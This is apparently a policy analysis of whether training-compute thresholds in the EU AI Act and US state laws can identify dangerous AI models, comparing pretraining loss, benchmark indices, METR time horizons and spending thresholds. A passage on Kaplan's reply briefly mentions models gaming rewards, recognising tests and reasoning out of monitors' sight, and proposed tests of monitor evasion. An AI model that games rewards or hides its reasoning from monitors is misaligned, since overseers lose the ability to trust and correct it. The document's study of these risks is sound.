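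Ruiloba Portilla considers repeated distillation harder to dismiss than the use of more inference in a released model, because the cost of producing good reasoning is falling quickly. The price of running one set of tests at a given level of ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is unstable, since a different way of averaging gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 if one group of models is left out. Cheap reasoning makes repeated distillation more practical, but it does not show that anyone is doing it.

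### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of this evidence comes from outside estimates, because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. He said these included some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some models used much less compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same figure while arguing that a limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed, would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

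McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms and expected the improvement to speed up as AI systems did more of the research. He concluded that a compute threshold of 10^26 operations could, on its own, miss some highly capable models. He also said that relying on this threshold had left the incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

The disclosure is important evidence because the company knows how much compute it used. When the Biden administration chose the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, it was a little more than the largest training runs had used. Three years later, a leading developer was still advancing the frontier with less compute than that threshold.

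However, the disclosure does not include a figure for any individual model or Anthropic's counting method. A total that covers only a model's own training could be far lower than one that includes generating synthetic data or training a teacher model. The word "most" also does not identify the models that used more. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the statement which releases a particular law covers, or whether other companies needed more compute for similar models. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but said the company does not have their figures.

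Anthropic still supports compute thresholds. McCandlish defended its June proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, and said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of them. The disclosure is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to avoid regulation, although a company that sells models also benefits from a reputation for efficiency.

### Too many models above a fixed line

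Developers as a whole keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold can cover more models every year and still miss efficient ones. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and knew of none above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, each with 90 percent confidence. It also forecasts that these counts will grow faster each year.

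The forecast starts from the total computing power likely to be available for AI. It then divides the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The forecast's totals may be too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models, or too high if developers have changed how they use compute since 2023. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that at least one large company did not need to train most of its 2026 models above 10^26.

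Relative thresholds are designed to keep the number of covered models small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a particular level of ability over time. A rule that covered the 20 largest training runs would still cover 20 models in 2028, when the EU's fixed threshold might cover 300.

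Another option is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. If the largest run then grew fourfold in a year, about the historical rate according to Heim and Koessler, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 and models between the two would no longer be covered. This keeps officials' workload manageable, but it makes efficient models even easier to miss, because smaller developers can use more compute without reaching the threshold as the largest runs grow.

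According to the forecast for 2028, lowering a fixed threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover more of the efficient models but roughly double the total number of models that officials have to oversee. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would reduce that number but would also leave out efficient models from small companies.

### Disputes over what to count

Two people can agree on a threshold and still get very different compute totals for the same model. The European guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, because they expect companies to move work into exempt categories (*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, 2025).

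| Use of compute | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | Include | Include |
| Generating private synthetic data | Include, with discarded samples | Include |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Include |
| Training a separate reward model | Leave out | Include |
| Failed experiments | Leave out if people only learn lessons from them | Include |
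| Training behind openly available weights that the developer builds on | Include | Leave out, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out if it does not also improve the model |

#### Synthetic data

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and its developer keeps the best 10 for training. The Commission counts the compute used to write all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If the answers are equally long and the developer trains the same model that wrote them, writing all 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on the 10 takes 60. A developer that counted only the 10 answers it kept would report 80 units instead of 260.

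The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can obtain, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer might exploit this exemption by publishing its data. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free resources, but suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, such as in the six months before the project began.

#### Teachers and failed runs

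How teacher models are counted makes the largest difference. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then a student with 5 × 10^24. Under the European guidelines, the student's total is 5 × 10^24 plus the compute the teacher used to generate any private data for it. Casper and colleagues would count about 2.05 × 10^26, roughly 40 times as much. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported less than $6 million in direct costs. That figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped train V3.

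The European rules also require a developer that starts from another model's weights to count the compute used to train them, but not a developer that trains a model on another model's answers. Either method can pass on much of the original model's ability. However, if developers had to count all of the original model's compute in both cases, a tiny model trained only to sort emails would exceed the threshold along with the dangerous ones.

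Casper and colleagues would count the compute spent on abandoned versions because a developer might train several models and release the best. Ten attempts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each would total 2 × 10^26, although the released model used only a tenth of that. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what the total is for. The Commission's approach makes more sense if the total is meant to indicate what one model can do, since an abandoned run adds nothing to that model's weights. The wider count is a better guide to the developer's resources and is harder to manipulate.

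#### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers can store numbers with fewer bits, which makes each operation faster but less exact. A chip can often perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so a developer cannot halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If the network learns nearly as much from the less exact operations, counting them equally also tracks capability more closely than weighting them by number of bits.

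#### How much the details matter

Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30 percent error is equivalent to a little over two months of growth, so their argument works for measurement errors. It fails for decisions about what to include in the total, because the fortyfold difference from counting a teacher's training is equivalent to more than two and a half years of growth.

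As training has changed, experts have moved towards counting more of the computation it uses. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to measure pretraining alone. In 2025, Erben, Heim and two colleagues recommended including all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, unless a specific exception applies. They acknowledge that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

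### Is a first filter enough?

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, published an influential critique of compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that many major improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds".

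Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they want it only as a first filter before capability tests, the role Koessler and colleagues also gave it. They compare this with American environmental regulation, where officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. The comparison is helpful but overstates how well compute measures risk, because a contaminant's concentration measures the harmful substance itself.

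The filter argument is weaker for dangerous models below the compute threshold than for harmless models above it. Testing would clear the harmless models, but the dangerous ones would never be tested.

There are two arguments for keeping compute as a filter. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Ord, although critical, argues that the most capable models will probably still use a lot of compute, since large models also benefit from longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla's data supports this for inference. Anthropic's disclosure weakens Ord's argument somewhat, but a model can use less than 10^26 FLOP and still be among the largest ever trained, so the disclosure is better evidence against that particular threshold than against using compute as a filter.

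Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that while progress depended on enormous pretraining runs, only a few companies could make it, and officials knew which ones to watch. If better algorithms and reasoning let many more companies build advanced models, that knowledge will no longer be enough. The European Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but it has to notice the model first, and it cannot examine every general-purpose model on the market. Caputo therefore expects the EU's compute presumption to matter more in practice than its wording suggests. He recommends more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of other inputs, such as data and inference compute.

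Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the thresholds but correct the compute totals to allow for unusually heavy inference and for a saving of up to ten times when a developer reuses a model. Ord mentions a simpler possibility, keeping the law's threshold of 10^26 for pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained further for long reasoning. Either change would catch some models that the present rules miss. But developers would lose some of the certainty that made compute attractive, because they would have to establish which techniques they had used and how much compute each had saved. Ord warns that a second threshold would blur the clear line that makes the current rules effective.

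A regulator could instead set the compute threshold so low that savings of this size do not matter. MIRI's proposed agreement would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. If reusing models and reasoning for longer each cut the training compute needed by a factor of ten, a developer at the 10^24 limit could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The limit would therefore have to be at least a hundred times lower than the level of concern, and lower still to allow for better algorithms. MIRI can accept the burden on harmless models because it wants to stop most frontier development. Lawmakers could hardly justify covering so many models with a law that only requires companies to publish safety information.

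A compute threshold that misses dangerous models is therefore a more serious problem when the law has no other way to cover them. The European Commission can designate such a model once it learns what the model can do, but the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act give officials no such power. All four use compute as their only filter for dangerous models, although the strongest defenders of compute thresholds recommend them only alongside other measures.

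## Would another single measure last longer than compute?

Thresholds based on training compute miss some capable models because developers keep finding ways to improve models without using more training compute. A replacement could measure something closer to ability, such as how well a model predicts text or how it scores on a range of tests. Lawmakers could also set thresholds for companies instead of individual models, based on how much a company earns or spends. How long each measure would last depends on the assumptions behind it about how developers build AI.

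### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, his post on OpenAI's website, describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and later training as a way of drawing them out. Individual tests become too easy after a few years, but he expects progress in prediction to remain informative.

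To measure loss, researchers give a pretrained model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If a model gives a probability of 1/2 to one correct token and 1/4 to the next, its loss over the two is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". OpenAI's test text is a sample of its own code. The table gives Pachocki's figures and, if he uses natural logarithms, the typical probability each implies for the correct token.

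| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Future models | About 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but "transformative" |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as building a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

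Loss has a clear advantage over compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, the compute total falls but the loss does not change. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who preferred loss for this reason. Researchers can also forecast loss from smaller training runs, so a loss limit could apply before a large run begins.

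But nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. So a lawmaker could not derive a limit of 0.70 from a particular harm, such as a novice making a pathogen. The limit would be a precaution against abilities nobody has identified yet.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. Laboratories use different data, which makes their loss figures hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out advances made after pretraining. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so loss also has a floor, whose value is unknown. Near the floor, small reductions may bring large gains in ability. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would halve the avoidable loss, and so would going from 0.70 to 0.65. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

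### How quickly loss is falling

Researchers would normally expect loss to fall more slowly over time, because under scaling laws each further reduction takes more compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the decline sped up instead in OpenAI's data on 13 models. When fitted with two straight lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

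A developer with a model at 0.76 would have needed about two years and nine months to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but would need less than five months at the later rate. Officials who set the limit at 0.70 at the end of 2025, expecting years to prepare, would have greatly overestimated how long they had.

The measurements are less certain than the fitted lines make them look. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but he doubts that this explains the acceleration. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work.

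Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Caputo warned in early 2025 that laws relied too heavily on pretraining just as its gains seemed to be running out. Pretraining progress has since sped up again, so a measure tied to one stage of training can become less useful and then useful again within a few years.

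### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to basing a limit on it, since reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

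His comparison of OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports it, shows how large the problem is. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The last column applies a hypothetical rule that would stop any model with a loss below 0.88.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Under a limit of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
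| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The rule would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

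Someone who shares Pachocki's view could answer that GPT-4.5 had more potential, and might have become the more capable of the two if OpenAI had given it the same later training as o3. A limit on loss makes some sense if its purpose is to stop developers from creating abilities they do not understand. It makes much less sense in a law about what a model can already do, because loss ranks these two models in the wrong order.

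Kaplan also worries that if developers could not improve pretraining, they would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pretrained bases have shown less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so some of this improvement may not be real. He also accepts part of Pachocki's case, because a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

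Loss and capability can also improve together. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November improved sharply on both. The two measures diverge most when developers make their gains after pretraining, and a regulator cannot predict when that will happen.

### Comparing loss between models

Even two ordinary language models may not have comparable losses, because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If the first model's tokenizer divides the file into 250 tokens and the second's divides it into 200, their losses are 0.80 and 1.00. A limit of 0.88 would stop only the first model, although neither predicts the file better.

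Dividing by bytes solves this problem. Both models in the example have a loss of about 0.29 bits per byte (200 divided by 1,000 and by the natural logarithm of 2). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested using this unit to compare models from different laboratories. Microsoft had already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because OpenAI shared its test set and both companies use the same tokenizer.

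Differences in training data are harder to remove. A model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code well, even if it is weak at other things. Pachocki notes that, because of their training data, how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had the same problem when they trained small models with the methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They could not compare loss on one fixed dataset while varying the training data, so they used ten benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and noisy, but they suggest that much of the progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which also make loss hard to compare.

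Developers could exploit this. A company that wanted to stay above a limit measured on code could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. Kaplan makes the general point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

Loss is also hard to apply to models that don't predict the next token. Text diffusion models begin with noise or blanks and refine a whole passage over several steps. Researchers can usually calculate only an upper bound on such a model's loss, so the model may appear to predict worse than it does and stay on the permitted side of a limit. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games, has no text loss at all. Any future system that acquired dangerous skills mainly through trial and error would raise the same problem. Loss accounts for better algorithms, which compute does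 not, but it depends more closely on one way of building AI.

### Combined benchmark scores

A benchmark index assumes less about a model's design because it uses only the answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats each model as having a general ability C and each benchmark as having a difficulty D. In simplified form, the expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, a model rated 140 should score 50 percent, one rated 150 should score 73 percent and one rated 160 should score 88 percent. Statisticians choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the available results. Models that were given different tests can still be placed on one scale, provided that those tests have enough other models in common.

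The index could rank o3 above GPT-4.5, which loss could not do. It would also register gains from distillation, better data or a new network design. But its units are a convention, as with IQ, and a rise from 127 to 137 may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 139 to 149. A law that set a threshold of 150 would have to specify a version of the index, because scores can change when statisticians add benchmarks and refit the model, and Anthropic already uses its own version.

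The choice of benchmarks can also change the conclusion. Epoch AI examined whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. An index built from one benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although other measures did. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Like SB 1047's equivalence clause, a general index may miss a model that is dangerous in only one field.

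High benchmark scores can also overstate practical ability. Researchers report in METR's *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written software changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

An index's results also depend on which models are included. METR used the Epoch index to estimate that Anthropic was improving at about twice the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models. A regulator who could test only public models might have reached a different conclusion.

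### Task time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

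Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR built the original scale. Researchers combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems that might take experts eight hours, and used human completion times as a common measure of difficulty. They then fitted a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + t/h), where h is the model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed on half of 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of 3-hour tasks.

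Lawmakers would have to choose a success rate as well as a task length. An 80 percent horizon suits a business that needs reliable work, but an attacker who can check the results may accept a lower rate. If each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of success, five attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

The time horizon is easier to understand than an index score or a loss, but the tasks used to measure it quickly become too easy for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so researchers had little basis for an upper estimate. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 had reached it.

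The estimated trend has also changed. METR first found that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated estimate of about three and a half months for recent models. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, or 21 months at the first rate and about ten and a half at the second.

The measure does not depend on network design, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That may not hold for a system with a very different mix of strengths. The tasks are also mostly about software, so an average over them would provide little information about biological weapons capabilities. They also have clear goals and answers that a program can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work, and slower growth than forecasts based on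 METR's chart.

A time horizon or an index also cannot replace compute as an early test. METR (2026) calls acceleration in these scores a "lagging metric", because researchers can observe it only after a model has the abilities. A developer could forecast a score before training, but the forecast would be much harder for a regulator to check than a count of chips and hours.

### The size of the developer

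Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The law would apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by a characteristic such as annual spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves rather than on the properties of a single model.

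A spending threshold does not depend on the type of network or the training method. It would cover a company that spent $2 billion a year on research whether it built transformers, diffusion models or a system that never stopped learning. It would also cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, if Anthropic's total spending was high enough. A company could not avoid the threshold by splitting its research among many small training runs.

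A spending threshold assumes that dangerous AI is expensive to develop. Suppose that developing a certain ability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Two years later, another company could develop it for about $111 million, well below a $1 billion threshold. Distillation and openly available weights make this more likely, since a small company can build on research that someone else paid for. Like compute, spending is an input, and its link to ability can weaken in much the same way.

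Lawmakers would also have to define research spending. A company might rent its chips through a partner or divide the work among subsidiaries, and a carmaker might spend $1 billion on self-driving software that poses none of the risks the law addresses. Revenue, which the state laws use to sort developers, is easier to audit but misses well-funded laboratories with no sales yet.

A spending threshold is better at identifying companies that can afford outside audits and strong security than at identifying dangerous models. Those companies are likely to remain important for some time even if AI design changes. But a law that used spending alone would miss a small company with a dangerous model, even if tests clearly showed the danger.

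### How to combine the measures

Pachocki and Kaplan agree that no single number is enough. Pachocki would set limits using other measurements as well as loss. According to IT之家, Kaplan's alternatives include capability benchmarks after full training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to help build its successor.

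How a rule combines its measures can matter as much as which measures it uses. Suppose a rule covers any model with a loss below 0.88 *or* an index score above 145. It would cover GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its score. If the rule used *and* instead, it would cover neither. A system that does not predict tokens would have no pretraining loss to measure, so it could meet the *or* rule through its test results but could never meet the *and* rule.

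## Which words in today's definitions would a different kind of AI escape?

A limit on pretraining loss could not apply to a system that never learned to predict tokens. Laws already in force may have similar gaps, because words such as "model", "trained" and "operations" describe AI as companies build it today. Some new designs may not fit those words, and others fit them all, but the law's numerical threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

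The table applies the definitions in the EU's AI Act and in the laws of California, New York and Illinois to six designs. The FRONTIER Act copies the states' wording on models, so its results would be much the same. The results are interpretations of the text, not settled law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

| Design | Is it a "model"? | Is it general-purpose, or a foundation model? | Which compute counts? | Who is the developer? | Main problem |
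|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning after release | Yes | Yes, if its abilities are broad | Unclear after release | Unclear if users' copies learn separately | Words |
| Text diffusion | Yes | Yes, if broad | All training | The company that trains it | Few problems |
| Reasons without writing words | Yes | Yes, if broad | Training, but not reasoning during use | The company that trains it | Number |
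| Many small models working as one | Each part is; the group is doubtful | Perhaps no single part | Probably each part separately | Unclear if several companies take part | Words and number |
| Narrow biological model | Yes | Probably not | All training, but the total rarely matters | The laboratory that trains it | Words |
| Analogue, quantum or living hardware | Probably | Yes, if broad | No clear total | The company that trains it | Words |

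### Where a model ends

People have to know what belongs to a model before they can count its compute. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents as well as academic papers. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. The model definitions often describe a model only in relation to a system. For today's neural networks, Sun, Parker and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

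That boundary would work less well for an AI that kept most of what it learned outside its parameters, such as in a searchable database. The database would be part of the system rather than the model, so the model might look harmless by itself. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that used up to three billion images, made a similar argument to regulators, saying that its algorithm was separate from its database and therefore neutral. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, so the case illustrates the argument but doesn't really test it.

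American and European law also use "model" differently. The state laws define an AI model as a kind of "machine-based system". A recital of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, describes models as components that are not AI systems on their own.

### A model that keeps learning

A continual learner would keep adjusting its weights while people used it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from a chatbot's memory of facts about its user, which changes only the model's input. In their study, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, they found no technique that could limit in advance how much continued learning would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

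The word "trained" is difficult to apply to a model that keeps learning after release. Suppose a company releases a model after 8×10^25 operations, and its further learning uses 10^23 a day. The state laws count later modifications by the developer, so the total would reach 10^26 after 200 days. California's SB 53, as the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces it, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. This model would already be in service when it became a frontier model, and the law leaves open whether it would then count as newly deployed.

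The European texts support two readings of when to stop counting a model's compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote a recital that counts compute meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which suggests that counting stops at release. But the guidelines also tell providers to monitor the total over the model's life and to include any compute that directly updates its parameters. On that reading, counting would continue for as long as the model learned.

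Learning during use also makes it unclear how much computation counts as training. Training usually takes six operations per active parameter for each token. If a model learned during use, about two of those would go to answering the user and four to learning from the exchange. A developer could report only the four, arguing that the answer was ordinary use. The guidelines favour counting all six, because they define a full training pass as both steps together.

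The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the "large pre-training run" as part of one model's life. This would suit a continual learner that began with such a run, since its provider would keep a single set of documents up to date. But a system that learned gradually from the beginning would have no large run to mark the start of its life.

It is also unclear who would be responsible when copies learn separately. If a million people each had a copy that adapted to them, the copies would soon become a million slightly different models. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may help decide who has modified a model. That would suggest the users had modified theirs, but hardly any of them would use enough compute to acquire legal duties.

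### When a modified model counts as new

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 2×10^25 FLOP.

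If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In this example, the original developer's secrecy would make the test six times stricter for the company that modified the model.

A relative test makes technical sense because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. But it can miss large changes in ability. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero greatly improved the model's mathematics with about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. An outside company that did the same would have stayed below the one-third threshold. It might still have become a provider under the broader test of a significant change in capabilities, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third test as the specific circumstance in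 which a company becomes a provider by modifying a model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure the change in behaviour instead. In their preferred method, testers score the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability, then add the differences:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

If the original model scores 5 in every area and the modified one scores 5, 6, 5 and 7, the distance is 3. Testers could also compare the models' answers to individual questions and correct for agreement by chance:

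similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 percent of questions and would agree on 60 percent by chance, their similarity is 0.5. This comparison can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the broad scores, since two models with equal scores may get different questions right.

Both methods depend on what a model does, so they would work for most designs that can answer questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold because they think no amount of change objectively makes a model new. They prefer the broad scores because, in their view, breadth makes a model general-purpose.

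That preference is a weakness when the concern is a dangerous capability. Sun and colleagues' four areas are attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Fine-tuning a model to design pathogens might barely change its scores in any of them. Comparing answers on a biology test would be more likely to detect the change.

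The American states leave more to developers. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. A memo from New York's governor, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that if an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the original developer's incident report can describe the limits of what the developer knows. This suggests that the original developer may still have to report incidents after someone else has changed its model.

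### Diffusion models and reasoning without words

Text diffusion models fit the existing definitions fairly well, because they can generate language and perform many tasks, and neither the AI Act nor the state laws require a model to produce one token after another. The European Commission has applied its method for estimating compute to an image diffusion model with a billion parameters. It multiplied 200,000 chip-hours by half the chip's peak speed of 3×10^14 operations per second and got about 10^23 FLOP. The same calculation would work for a text diffusion model, although it might need more or less compute to reach the same ability as a transformer that predicts tokens.

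A model can also reason internally, for example by passing its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a word. Such a model would still be general-purpose if its abilities were broad, because the definitions do not depend on visible reasoning. But the usual formula for compute, six operations per parameter per token, would give a total ten times too low if training sent every token through all the layers ten times. The hardware method would avoid this error because it depends on how long the chips ran.

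The European training-compute threshold may still be a poor guide to capability, as it is for models that reason in text. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts DeepSeek-R1's training at about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Reasoning internally would not change how the thresholds apply to such a model, but it would matter more for rules that require developers to keep records of reasoning. Caparelli Piochi therefore proposes that developers disclose any reasoning their models do not write down.

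### Many small models working as one

Suppose a company trains 20 specialist models with 8×10^24 FLOP each. One writes code, another searches scientific papers, and a coordinating program divides each job among them. Together they took 1.6×10^26 FLOP to train, but each is below both the European and American thresholds.

In Europe, the result could depend on how the company combines its models. The Commission's guidelines add up the compute of different models when a developer merges or averages their weights, but they have no such rule for separate models that exchange messages. If the company merged all 20 models into one network, its total would be 16 times the European threshold. If it left them separate, the presumption of high-impact capabilities would probably apply to none of them, even if the group could do the same work.

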